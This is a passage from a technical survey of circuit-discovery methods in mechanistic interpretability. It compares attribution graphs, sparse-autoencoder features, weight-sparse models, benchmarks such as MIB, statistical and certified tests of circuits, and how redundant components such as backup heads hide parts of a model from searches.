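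The frozen values also supply information that a circuit would have to compute itself. In an example from Ameisen and colleagues, a prompt mentions "Aunt Sally" and ends with "Aunt". The graph correctly traces the answer "Sally" to the earlier "Sally", but doesn't explain the interesting part, why the model attended to that word. Error nodes can hide just as much of the computation. When the researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a scrambled request for malware, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so they couldn't trace why the model refused.

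Ameisen and colleagues don't present their graphs as minimal sufficient sets. Their simplified diagrams deliberately omit "boring" features that the model needs, such as those that recognize a math problem, and the researchers did not measure whether the diagrams are sufficient. They tested particular claims by changing features in the original model. The results mostly agreed with the graphs, but the researchers often had to set a feature to a negative multiple of its value because setting it to zero had too little effect on the output.

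They also compared how the original and local replacement models respond to the same change. One layer later, the responses pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the differences grew considerably over later layers. So although the two models produce the same output on the prompt, they may compute it differently.

*Through the Looking Glass* (2026) traces a prediction back to the components it depended on, then to the components those depended on. In one test, ablating a pruned graph with 0.26% of the model's components changed the prediction every time. But in a test of sufficiency, which kept the graph and replaced everything else, a larger graph preserved the prediction less often than a smaller one. The paper concludes that finding a sufficient set needs its own search.

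*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) divides a model's weights into small pieces and compares two ways of pruning them for a single prediction. Keeping only the pieces needed for the prediction gives small graphs that often look easy to interpret. Requiring the prediction to hold even when the other pieces are set adversarially gives much larger graphs. The paper argues that only graphs that meet this stricter requirement describe the model's computation faithfully.

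Testing features one at a time, as ACDC does with edges, works poorly with cross-layer transcoders. *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate* (2026) found that most features had no effect when ablated alone, which it attributes to redundancy. On average, only about 185 features in Gemma-2-2B and 255 in Llama-3.2-1B had any effect, so larger circuits had to be filled with features chosen at random. Circuits chosen by gradient-based rankings kept improving beyond that size.

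### How well feature scores predict interventions

Choosing features by their estimated effects makes sense only if the estimates are accurate. Many researchers instead choose features whose activity correlates with the behavior. Guo, Li and Chen (2026) show in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* that this can be misleading. Gemma-2-9B gives "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 as the language people speak in Turkey. Ablating the feature that a correlation-based method ranked first barely changed this probability, but ablating the one it ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403.

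Guo and colleagues used four pairs of models and autoencoders to compare gradient estimates with predictions from a linear probe, which fits a straight line between a feature's activity and the model's output across prompts. Among single-feature ablations that had an effect, the gradient correctly predicted whether the output would rise or fall in 91% to 97% of cases, compared with 17% to 35% for the probe.

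The probe does worse than guessing, probably because it often predicts no change. It reads only the last token position, so if a feature is active only on earlier tokens, it predicts that ablating the feature will change nothing. Guo and colleagues also prove, more generally, that correlations between activations and outputs on ordinary prompts can't determine what the model will do after an ablation, because the ablation can create an activation unlike any that those prompts produce. Gradients, by contrast, are computed from the model itself.

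Gradients are less reliable for predicting how one feature affects another. In *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026), Karl Li studies TopK autoencoders, which give every feature a score, keep the k highest and set the rest to zero. Suppose k is 2 and three features score 5.0, 3.0 and 2.9. If an ablation in an earlier layer lowers the second feature's score to 2.8, the third feature replaces it in the top two. The third feature's activation jumps from 0 to 2.9, and the second's falls from 3.0 to 0. An ordinary attribution graph is computed as if the same features stay active, so it predicts only that the second feature's activation drops from 3.0 to 2.8.

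Across five public pairs of TopK autoencoders, ablating one feature changed which features were active in the next layer in 74% to 89% of cases. Li's margin graph accounts for these changes by adding the predicted change to every feature's score and then selecting the top k again. In Pythia-70M, this cut the median error in the predicted activations from 0.739 to 0.121, on a scale where 1 is the error from predicting no change.

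However, the margin graph was worse at predicting what the model would do. When Li inserted each graph's predicted activations into the model on subject–verb agreement, the average error in the logit difference was 0.285 for the margin graph and 0.146 for the ordinary one, compared with 0.237 for predicting no change. When one feature replaces another, the SAE's description of the activation changes more than the activation itself, and a change in the error term makes up the difference. Li's test held the error term fixed, so nothing offset the exaggerated change. Some of the switching between features is therefore due more to the SAE's description than to the model's behavior.

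The problem also depends on the type of autoencoder. In one that keeps every positive score, activations rise smoothly from zero. The ordinary graph's median error with this type was only 0.075.

Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, tested whether the effects of individual features add up. They removed different combinations of the 16 most active features at one layer and token position. Adding up the individual effects ranked the combinations very accurately, with an average rank correlation of 0.978 over 18 pairings of model and behavior. Including effects for pairs of features raised it to 0.996. The same activations were harder to describe this way when divided along random directions instead of SAE features.

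This is encouraging for methods that score features individually, but the test was much less demanding than a circuit test. Ma and colleagues left the rest of the activation in place, including the error term, and changed only one layer, whereas feature circuits usually span many.

### A different dictionary gives different candidates

Heads and neurons are fixed once a model is trained, but features also depend on how researchers train the dictionary. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs that differed only in their random starting values. When they trained dictionaries of about 131,000 features on an MLP block in Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features were shared across starting values. Features varied more between runs with TopK autoencoders than with an older type. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE is a useful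 way to divide up activations, but not a definitive list of the features a model uses.

The choice of dictionary can change the size of the smallest set as well as its members. Suppose a model represents a plural subject as the vector (1, 1). A dictionary with a feature in that direction needs only one feature to represent the vector, while a dictionary with only the features (1, 0) and (0, 1) needs two. Both dictionaries represent the vector exactly, and the model is the same.

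Larger dictionaries also tend to have more specific features. Ameisen and colleagues wrote 12 prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them, because each relevant feature covered only some of the contexts. They therefore group similar features by hand and treat each group as one unit, which makes the graph smaller but adds another subjective choice.

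Dictionaries from different training runs still have a lot in common. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) finds that the features that reappear across runs carry most of the useful information. The others rarely reappear individually, but they tend to lie in the same regions of the activation space, so different runs may divide up the same information in different ways.

Li found that matching the features of two dictionaries one to one reconstructed only 22% of an attribution graph, while writing each feature as a combination of several from the other dictionary reconstructed 57%. Comparing circuits feature by feature can therefore make them look more different than they are. A feature circuit can only be called minimal relative to a particular dictionary, because a search with another one could find a smaller circuit.

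### Training models to have smaller circuits

Researchers can avoid a separate dictionary by making the model itself sparse. OpenAI's *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* trained small models on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after each training step. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron had few connections.

They then used learned masks to find a small circuit for each of 20 simple coding tasks, replacing everything outside the circuit with average values. At equal task performance, circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model that predicted code equally well.

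One circuit, with 12 nodes and 9 edges, closes a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another distinguishes single marks from double ones. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the string.

Another circuit tracks how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal from opening brackets over all the preceding text. The researchers predicted that a long list would dilute the average and cause mistakes. They confirmed this in the full sparse model and in ordinary models with similar abilities.

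Even these circuits aren't guaranteed to be minimal. The search often kept nodes that made almost no difference, and the researchers removed them by hand. Sparse models also take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models with the same abilities, so the researchers don't expect to build frontier models this way. As an alternative, they trained a sparse model alongside an existing ordinary one, with learned maps that translate between their activations. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the ordinary model's activations, the ordinary model became much more likely to use the other type.

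Sparsifying an existing model takes less compute than training a sparse one from scratch. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (Draye, Lei and colleagues, 2025) adds an on-off gate to each connection that an attention head makes between two token positions. Further training closes as many gates as possible while keeping the model's prediction error close to its original level. After this training, GPT-2 used only 0.22% of these connections, and the 7-billion-parameter OLMo used 0.44%.

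The sparse models also had smaller circuits. They needed 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer edges, depending on the task, to account for 90% of the logit difference. Draye and colleagues also built attribution graphs for GPT-2 and measured which parts of the attention layers carried each edge between features. The sparse model needed 16.1 times fewer connections between positions (key–query pairs) and 3.4 times fewer heads than the original model to reach 90% of the total attribution. This makes it more practical to study the attention patterns that attribution graphs normally leave unexplained.

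These circuits are in the retrained model, and the original may work differently even though its predictions are similar. The search method may also account for some of the difference in size. Draye and colleagues ranked components by their individual effects and added them in that order until the circuit reached 90%. On a task that involves copying a sequence of letters, this took 61 heads in the original GPT-2 and 9 in the sparse version. If many of the original's heads can replace one another, this method could have included more of them than necessary.

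## How the methods compare: benchmarks, statistical tests and stability

Researchers have usually chosen their own tasks, ablations and circuit sizes when testing a search method, so published scores are hard to compare. To evaluate the methods on the same terms, they have checked whether each one recovers a known circuit, scored them on a shared benchmark, and repeated searches with different prompts to see whether the circuits change.

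### Recovering a known circuit

The oldest comparison uses circuits that people found by hand. Conmy and colleagues treated recovery of these circuits as a classification problem, and *IBCircuit* (2026) does the same. Components in the hand-found circuit count as positives, and all others count as negatives. The researcher lets the search keep increasing numbers of components and records the share of positives found and the share of negatives wrongly included. By this measure, the new method in *IBCircuit* beat ACDC and the other methods in the comparison on IOI, but ACDC did better on Greater-Than. The paper suggests that Greater-Than is harder to learn from because many years are correct.

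This test assumes that the hand-found circuit is right and is the only one. Suppose the known circuit in the toy model is {a, c} and a search returns {b, c}, which works just as well. That result includes one of the two positives and one of the two negatives, so it scores no better than guessing. The IOI reference circuit also has known flaws. It failed its discoverers' own completeness test and contains heads that a smaller circuit can do without.

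Researchers can build a model around a known circuit instead of relying on circuits found by hand. Tracr, a compiler that DeepMind released in 2023, turns a short program into the weights of a transformer, so the correct circuit follows from the program. However, Miller and colleagues found that ACDC and two other methods all recovered such circuits perfectly once the ablations matched, so researchers can't use the easiest compiled models to tell which method is better. Compiled weights also look very different from trained weights.

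InterpBench, from 2024, is a set of small transformers trained to contain a chosen circuit. During training, researchers swapped activations between inputs and adjusted the weights until swapping a component in the circuit had the effect expected from the program that the circuit implements, and swapping any other component had no effect. This gives more natural weights but rules out backup components, so a method can do well on InterpBench without being able to handle redundancy.

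### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

In 2025, Mueller and colleagues released the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), which mostly tests search methods on ordinary language models, where nobody knows the right circuit. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes its circuit track. The tasks are IOI, addition and subtraction with numbers of up to two digits, multiple-choice questions whose answer is in the prompt, and school science questions from the AI2 Reasoning Challenge (ARC), which has an easy and a hard set. The models are GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B. MIB uses only the 12 task-model pairs in which the model is at least 75% accurate. It also keeps a private test set, so entrants can't fit their circuits to it.

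Each entrant supplies either a ranking of the edges or nine circuits, with sizes from 0.1% to 50% of the model. Everything outside the circuit takes its value from a prompt with a different right answer. If f(k) is the normalized faithfulness of the circuit that keeps a share k of the edges, MIB's two scores are

CPR = ∫₀¹ f(k) dk

CMD = ∫₀¹ |1 − f(k)| dk.

CPR, the integrated circuit performance ratio, is the area under the faithfulness curve, and higher is better. CMD, the integrated circuit–model distance, is the area between the curve and 1, so circuits that match the model perfectly at every size score 0. CPR is suited to finding the parts that help a model do a task, and CMD to explaining what the model does, including its mistakes.

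In practice, MIB measures faithfulness at a few circuit sizes and joins the points with straight lines. Half of the area lies between circuits with 50% of the edges and the full model, while circuits with less than 1% of the edges account for less than 1% of the area. A ranking whose circuits have zero faithfulness up to 50% of the edges still gets a CPR of 0.25, because the line rises from 0 to 1 between that point and the full model. The scores therefore depend very little on the small circuits that researchers most want to find.

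The table shows some of Arad and colleagues' results. The InterpBench column shows how well each method ranks the edges of a known circuit above other edges. For EAP-IG, "inputs" means the method blends the two prompts' input embeddings, and "activations" means it blends activations inside the model.

| Method | InterpBench recovery | CMD, GPT-2 on IOI | CPR, GPT-2 on IOI | CMD, Llama on hard ARC | CPR, Llama on hard ARC |
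|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.44 | 0.75 | – | 0.74 | – |
| EAP, mean ablation | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| EAP, interchange ablation | 0.73 | 0.03 | 1.20 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| EAP-IG (inputs) | 0.71 | 0.03 | 1.85 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| EAP-IG (activations) | 0.81 | 0.03 | 1.82 | 0.37 | 0.63 |

The CPR of 1.85 and the CMD of 0.03 must come from different series of circuits produced by the same method, because CMD can never be less than CPR − 1 for a single series. Keeping only the edges that help the task raises CPR. Also keeping some that hurt it makes the circuit behave more like the full model, which lowers CMD.

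In MIB's original results, gradient estimates and learned masks did better than other approaches, and scoring edges usually worked better than scoring whole components. The component version of EAP-IG had a CPR of only 0.76 on IOI in GPT-2, but on multiple-choice questions in Llama it scored 1.87, compared with 1.05 for the edge version.

Success on InterpBench didn't predict success on the language models. EAP with mean ablation recovered the known circuit better than EAP with interchange ablation, but its CMD on IOI in GPT-2 was almost ten times as high. Part of that gap probably comes from the test, which always uses interchange ablation.

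### The shared task

The 2025 BlackboxNLP workshop held a competition based on MIB. Three teams entered eight methods in the circuit track, most of them improvements to existing methods.

Mondorf and colleagues combined scores from several methods. One approach averages the scores from EAP and the two versions of EAP-IG, another starts Edge Pruning from EAP-IG scores, and a hybrid averages all four sets of scores. The hybrid had the highest CPR on IOI in GPT-2, at 2.43, compared with 2.30 for patching every edge exactly.

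Nikankin and colleagues kept EAP-IG's scores but changed how they used them to choose edges. They resampled the training prompts and dropped edges whose estimated effect kept changing sign. They then reserved a fixed share of the circuit for edges with positive effects and filled the rest by absolute score. They also replaced greedy selection with integer linear programming, which finds the best combination of yes-or-no choices. This gave the best or joint-best CMD on most of the IOI models, but on multiple-choice questions in Llama it scored 0.45, far worse than plain EAP's 0.09.

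Brunello and colleagues scored whole paths from input to output instead of single edges. Their method did well on IOI in GPT-2, with a CMD of 0.02, but poorly on the same task in Qwen, where its CMD was 0.57.

Arad and colleagues conclude that no method clearly won, because the best one depended on the metric. Many combinations of method and task have no score, and the organizers didn't measure running time. On IOI, most of the leading methods had a CMD between 0.01 and 0.04, so the task no longer separates them well.

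### The 2026 leader and the problem of overshoot

By September 2026, a learned-mask method called Matryoshka Attribution (MAttr) led the MIB leaderboard with an average score of 5.6, compared with 1.95 for the runner-up. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka attribution*, designed it to learn one ranking that works at every circuit size. Each component i has a score sᵢ. At every training step, the method picks a random size k and gives each component a gate of

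σ(sᵢ + cₖ),

where σ is the sigmoid function and cₖ is whatever number makes all the gates add up to k. Training then adjusts the scores to improve the partly ablated model's answers. This replaces the sparsity penalty that other learned-mask methods need, and one training run gives circuits of every size. After a single simple training step, the expected scores are equivalent to those of integrated gradients, so the method can be seen as starting from that estimate and correcting it.

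The circuits are nested, meaning each one contains all the smaller ones. This restriction could exclude the smallest sufficient set, which might not belong to any nested series. But when Arora and colleagues trained two other mask methods separately at each size, the resulting circuits were also nearly nested, so the restriction may make little difference in practice.

An average CPR of 5.6 means that the circuits' normalized logit difference averaged more than five times the full model's. By the inequality above, their average CMD must be at least 4.6, while a random ranking scores about 0.7. The circuits favor the right answer far more strongly than the model does, so the CPR score is evidence that MAttr is good at finding helpful parts, but not that its circuits behave like the model.

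Vaidyanathan and colleagues examined this overshoot using the circuits of whole components that MAttr's developers released. They compared them with circuits from their own method, JuntaLearner, which learns which sets of components do the most damage when removed together. MAttr had the higher CPR, but most of its lead came from the area above 1. Averaging their totals over the 12 pairs of task and model gives a CMD of 0.92 for MAttr and 0.24 for JuntaLearner. This comparison puts MAttr at a disadvantage, since its developers trained those circuits to raise the logit difference rather than to match the full model's.

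Both groups also propose scores that give small circuits more weight. Vaidyanathan and colleagues cap faithfulness at 1 and average it over circuit size on a logarithmic scale, so that going from 0.1% to 1% of the model counts as much as going from 10% to 100%. They compare two faithfulness curves for subject–verb agreement in Qwen3-1.7B, one that rises from the smallest circuits onward and another that stays at zero until about 1% of the model and then overshoots 1. The second curve scores higher than the first on CPR (1.01 to 0.94) but lower on the new score (0.59 to 0.76). On MIB, MAttr scored higher than JuntaLearner for faithfulness under the new score, so overshoot doesn't explain all of MAttr's success.

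Arora and colleagues use a similar average but replace faithfulness with the share of prompts on which the circuit ranks the right answer above the wrong one. On this score, MAttr was either the best method or close behind integrated gradients, depending on the kind of component. Its standard training samples the circuit size k uniformly between 1 and the number of components, so half the steps use circuits larger than half the model. Sampling small circuits more often let it beat integrated gradients.

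### Comparing circuits of equal size

Comparing methods at one small circuit size can give very different results. Makou and colleagues cut EAP-IG's circuits to the size of ACDC's in five Pythia models. In the four larger models, EAP-IG's circuits kept 2% to 15% of the model's accuracy, while ACDC's kept 79% to 99%. EAP-IG needed 1.5 to 5 times as many edges as ACDC to be faithful. ACDC, the slower method, was therefore much better at finding small circuits, probably because it tests each removal in the partly ablated model and EAP-IG doesn't.

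A fair comparison also has to give each method the same prompts. Geng and colleagues use the same 100 prompts for each search with EAP, EAP-IG, ACDC and a version of Subnetwork Probing. They record the order in which ACDC deletes edges and take the circuit when it reaches the size they want.

### Statistical tests of published circuits

A faithfulness score doesn't show whether a circuit differs from the model by more than chance would explain. Shi and colleagues addressed this in 2024, in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, by turning three requirements into statistical tests:

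- **Equivalence:** the circuit should do better than the model on about half of the prompts and worse on the other half. The circuit fails if the share is too far from half.
- **Independence:** once the circuit is gone, the output of the remaining model should carry no information about the original output.
- **Minimality:** removing any edge of the circuit should matter more than removing an edge that is known to be unnecessary. To get unnecessary edges for comparison, the researchers added random paths to the circuit.

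Of the six circuits tested, the two in models compiled with Tracr met the ideal requirements. The other four came from trained transformers and met the requirements only to varying degrees. These four circuits are for IOI, Greater-Than, the Docstring task and the continuation of repeated sequences.

Passing is weaker evidence than failing, because a test with few prompts can miss a real difference. The equivalence test also doesn't measure the size of each difference. In the earlier example with two prompts, the model's logit differences were 4 and 1 and the circuit's were 2 and 2. The circuit's value is below the model's on the first prompt and above it on the second, so a test that counts only which is higher would accept the circuit, although it matches the model on neither prompt. Because the minimality test removes one edge at a time, it can't detect a pair of edges that cancel each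 other.

### Consistency and specificity

A circuit can pass tests of sufficiency and necessity but still reveal little about a task if the same components would appear for any task. Michael Li and Nishant Subramani checked for this in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, using six tasks and five models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. They used EAP-IG and relevance patching to find a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts per task, keeping the top 10% of components. They then defined the task's circuit as all components that appeared in at least half of the prompt circuits.

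They measured consistency as the share of a prompt's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit. For specificity, they compared a task's accuracy loss from zero-ablating its own circuit with its average loss from ablating the other five tasks' circuits.

When the components were attention heads and MLP blocks, the circuits were consistent, with a median share of 88.6% for EAP-IG and 78.4% for relevance patching. But they weren't specific to their tasks. With EAP-IG, ablating a task's own circuit lowered accuracy on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating another task's circuit did. With relevance patching, the difference was 5.4 points.

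The results reversed for single MLP neurons. Ablating a task's own neurons did far more damage than ablating another task's, but a median of only about 4% of a prompt's circuit recurred across the task. For most tasks, hardly any neurons appeared in the circuits of at least 85% of the prompts.

MLP blocks explain much of the overlap between tasks. They made up 93.5% and 98.5% of the EAP-IG circuits in the two Gemma models. Gemma-2-2B has 234 components, of which only 26 are MLP blocks. A circuit with 10% of the components contains 23, so two such circuits made entirely of MLP blocks must share at least 20. Having so few blocks to choose from also makes high consistency easier to achieve.

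Circuits made only of attention heads can be more specific. Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked the heads in three models on up to five tasks, then measured the damage to the target task minus the average damage to the others. The table shows this difference averaged over 15 model-task pairs, with extra weight on small circuits. All the methods in the table rank heads by how much they help the task, so heads that hurt it come last.

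| Method | Faithfulness | Damage when removed | Damage minus harm to other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| JuntaLearner, one setting per model | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.48 |
| Exact patching of each head | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.47 |
| EAP | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.45 |
| MAttr | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.36 |
| EAP-IG | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.29 |

MAttr trains by ablating everything outside the circuit, which is how researchers measure faithfulness. JuntaLearner trains by ablating the circuit itself, so their results differ. In Qwen3, EAP-IG was among the best methods at damaging the target task on four of five tasks, but on three it harmed the other tasks more than the target because it kept choosing the same heads across tasks.

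Exact patching scored almost as well as JuntaLearner, so the learned method's advantage here is mainly speed on large models. On the slowest task in Llama-3.1-8B, JuntaLearner took 14 to 16 minutes, compared with 97 for exact patching. In the two smaller models, exact patching was faster. JuntaLearner scored higher with the best setting for each task, but that setting was chosen using the same score that is reported, so the higher figures are probably optimistic.

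### What happens when the prompts change

If a circuit describes how a model does a task, a search with slightly different prompts should find much the same circuit. Méloux and colleagues tested this for EAP-IG in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, which treats a circuit as an estimate from a sample. They resampled the prompts, paraphrased them and varied the search settings. Even paraphrases that left the model's behavior the same could change the circuit markedly.

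Some of this variation may be noise in the search, but the model may also handle different prompts in different ways. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao first examined searches whose prompts mix two tasks. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a circuit for addition had a faithfulness of −0.17 on entity binding, where the model must recall which object is in which box. The circuit for entity binding scored 0.12 on addition. But a single circuit found on an equal mixture of both tasks scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on entity binding, at least as good as the circuits for each task alone.

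Each of the three circuits contained the top 5% of edges. In the mixed circuit, 28% of the edges appeared in both single-task circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit, and 2% in neither. So the search had combined parts of two mechanisms, and the mixed circuit's high faithfulness did not reveal this.

They then wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing the syntax, difficulty or subject matter but keeping the rule for the right answer. They found a circuit for each variant and tested it on others. A transfer failed if the circuit performed worse on the other variant than that variant's own circuit did, by more than the estimated noise.

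| Result for a pair of variants | Pairs out of 136 |
|---|---|
| Both circuits worked on the other variant | 43 |
| Only one circuit worked on the other variant | 86 |
| Neither circuit worked on the other variant | 7 |

In one large failure, a Qwen2.5-7B circuit for recalling the first object in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on that task but only 0.27 when the question was about the eighth object. If transfer works in only one direction, one mechanism may contain the other, or the two may partly overlap.

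Edge overlap was a poor predictor of whether circuits would transfer. The median overlap (IoU) was 0.54 when both circuits worked, 0.55 when only one did, and 0.45 when neither did.

Rai and colleagues suggest grouping prompts before searching for circuits. Their method computes EAP-IG scores for each prompt, clusters prompts with similar scores, and finds one circuit per cluster. The circuits differed in which prompts they worked on, but the researchers treat the clusters as hypotheses about separate mechanisms that still need testing.

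Further training of the model can also change the result. Owusu and colleagues found that circuits for the anchoring effect transferred well between low and high anchors within one model. Small circuits transferred less reliably between a base model and its instruction-tuned version, although the important edges stayed in roughly the same layers.

### Certifying that a circuit would not change

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, developed a way to guarantee some stability for any search method. It treats the method as a black box and works as follows:

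1. Make many random subsamples of the prompts, deleting each prompt with probability p.
2. Run the search on every subsample.
3. For each component, estimate the probability that the search includes it.
4. Include the component if this probability is confidently above a threshold τ, such as 95%. Exclude it if the probability of leaving it out is above τ. Otherwise, abstain, which also leaves it out of the final circuit.

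The guarantee covers any combination of up to r changes to the list of prompts, where each change adds, removes or replaces one prompt, and

r = ⌊log(1.5 − τ) / log p⌋.

The brackets mean rounding down. To derive the formula, suppose someone replaces r prompts. A subsample omits all of them with probability pʳ, in which case the search uses only unchanged prompts. The replacements can therefore affect the search in at most a fraction 1 − pʳ of subsamples. If the search included a component with probability above τ before the replacement, it still includes that component with probability above τ − (1 − pʳ), which is at least one half when pʳ ≥ 1.5 − τ.

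With p = 0.6 and τ = 0.95, which Anani and colleagues use for image classifiers, the formula gives 1.17, so the certificate covers one change. Covering more changes requires deleting more of the data. At the same threshold, covering 59 changes, the largest number they report, would require deleting about 99% of the prompts in each subsample, which is practical only with a very large set of prompts.

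The argument above shows that each certified component keeps a majority of the votes. This is slightly weaker than their description of the guarantee, which is that the decision about each one stays the same. Suppose the search includes a component in 96% of subsamples, and someone adds a prompt that makes the search drop that component whenever a subsample contains the prompt. With p = 0.6, the component's share falls to 0.6 × 96%, or about 58%. That is still a majority, but a new run with the 95% threshold would abstain.

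The method was applied to EAP-IG on GPT-2 small, and the original and certified circuits were compared by the size at which each reached its best accuracy. Both reached 100% on ordinary test prompts.

| Task | Edges in the EAP-IG circuit | Edges in the certified circuit |
|---|---|---|
| IOI | 30% | 12.9% |
| A harder version of IOI | 20% | 12.5% |
| Greater-Than | 4% | 1% |

The certified circuits were smaller because the method discards components that appear only for some samples of prompts. They are still large, with 12.9% of GPT-2 small's edges, or about 4,200. The researchers chose the best values of p and τ for each task, which may have increased the difference. Reusing computation across the subsamples kept the time to about 2.4 times that of a single search.

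Certified circuits for the image classifier ResNet-101 averaged 95% accuracy on ImageNet photographs, compared with 83% for ordinary circuits and 78% for the full model. These figures are weak evidence of faithfulness, because each circuit is for one class and is tested only on images of that class. A circuit for the crocodile class could score 100% by classifying every image as a crocodile.

The certificate doesn't show that a circuit is sufficient or minimal, or that it reflects how the model works. If the search makes the same mistake on every subsample, the method will certify the mistake. The method also treats each component separately. In the toy model, if the search picks a half the time and b the other half, the method abstains on both and leaves {c}, which doesn't work. The certificate covers only a limited number of changes, so it doesn't guarantee that the circuit would stay the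 same if all the prompts were reworded. The certified searches by Hadad and colleagues instead prove that a fixed circuit matches the model over a range of inputs.

### Choosing a method

The table compares the main methods by compute, score and guarantee. The score is each method's CPR on IOI in GPT-2 small, where the shared task reports it.

| Method | Cost | CPR | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
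| EAP | Two forward passes and one backward pass per pair of prompts | 1.20 | None |
| EAP-IG | About five times as much as EAP | 1.85 | None |
| Exact patching | One forward pass per edge for each pair of prompts | 2.30 | The exact effect of each edge alone |
| Edge Pruning, starting from EAP-IG scores | A training run for each circuit size | 2.37 | None |
| MAttr | One training run for all sizes | 5.6 (leaderboard average) | None |
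| JuntaLearner | One training run for all sizes | – | None |
| ACDC | One test per edge, in sequence | – | Each edge it kept mattered when tested |
| Certified Circuits | About 2.4 times as much as the search it uses | – | Each certified component keeps its majority after up to r changes to the prompts |
| Certified greedy removal | Minutes to an hour for networks with fewer than 100 components | – | The circuit matches the model over a range of inputs |

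EAP-IG is a reasonable choice for a first look at a large model. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit that includes many of these methods, recommends it as the default. The circuits EAP-IG finds are often larger than necessary, so a search that tests removals, such as ACDC or Edge Pruning, is a useful next step for someone who needs a short list of parts. In a model small enough to patch every head exactly, there is little reason to rely on estimates.

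Researchers who want to disable a behavior should choose a circuit by how much removing it damages that behavior and others. JuntaLearner and exact patching did best on this test, and a high faithfulness score is a poor substitute for it. MAttr is suited to finding the parts that most help a model give the right answer, but researchers who want to explain the model's actual behavior should check CMD or compare the circuit's outputs with the model's on each prompt.

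Only formal verification can prove that a circuit and the model agree on all nearby inputs, which matters when a safety decision depends on the circuit, but so far it works only on very small networks. For larger models, researchers can repeat the search on reworded prompts and test each circuit on the prompts used to find the others. None of these methods shows what the parts of a circuit do. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) points out that existing benchmarks, including MIB, score only how well a method locates a circuit, and that people still do most of the interpretation.

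## How redundancy hides components from the search

Many searches test whether a component matters by changing only that component. If another component can do the same job, the output barely changes, and the search may discard a component the model uses.

### Why single ablations miss duplicated parts

In the toy model, min(1, a + b) × c, the result of changing one component depends on the state of the others. The table gives the output before and after each change.

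| Starting point | Change | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything clean | Ablate one component | 1 → 1 | 1 → 1 | 1 → 0 | 1 → 1 |
| Everything ablated | Restore one component | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| Only c clean | Restore one more component | 0 → 1 | 0 → 1 | – | 0 → 0 |

Standard noising and denoising (the first two rows) find only c, even when used together. The test in the third row finds both a and b, but the researcher has to know to keep c clean.

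Components can be redundant without being exact copies. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, describes two neurons that can each drive a third close to its maximum response, so ablating just one has little effect. One of the two might detect geography terms and the other political terms, yet they could look interchangeable on a narrow set of prompts. Mueller therefore recommends searching with more varied prompts.

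*A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) constructs extreme cases in which patching any one of several components is enough to produce the behavior, but no single ablation removes it.

### Backup heads and the Hydra effect

Researchers first saw this problem with the backup heads in the IOI circuit. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured what these eight heads do when the name movers are missing. On their prompts, removing the name movers lowered the logit difference from 2.57 to 2.29, while the backups' direct contribution rose from 0.57 to 1.68. When they removed the name movers but held the backups at their usual outputs, the logit difference fell by a further 0.57, so the backups' response causes part of the recovery.

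McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found similar behavior in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model with 32 layers. They used 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played, and measured each layer in two ways:

- The direct effect is how much the layer's own output raises the logit of the model's top answer.
- The total effect is how much that logit changes when they replace the layer's output with its value on another prompt.

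If later layers also rely on a layer, ablating it should do at least as much damage as its direct effect on the output suggests. In experiments, ablation did less damage than that for most layers and prompts. Ablating one attention layer often made a later attention layer contribute more. This is called the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grows new heads.

Compensation was strongest in the middle layers, where it restored about 70% of the lost logit. At layer 23, the size of the layer's direct effect explained 92% of the variation in how much later layers compensated. Chinchilla was trained without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. Dropout therefore can't be the general explanation for backups, though Wang and colleagues had suggested it as the cause in GPT-2.

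Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, extended the measurements to single attention heads and ordinary text, using several families of models. They define self-repair as

(change in the correct token's logit) − (change in the head's direct effect).

For example, if ablating a head removes a direct effect of 0.5 but the logit falls by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

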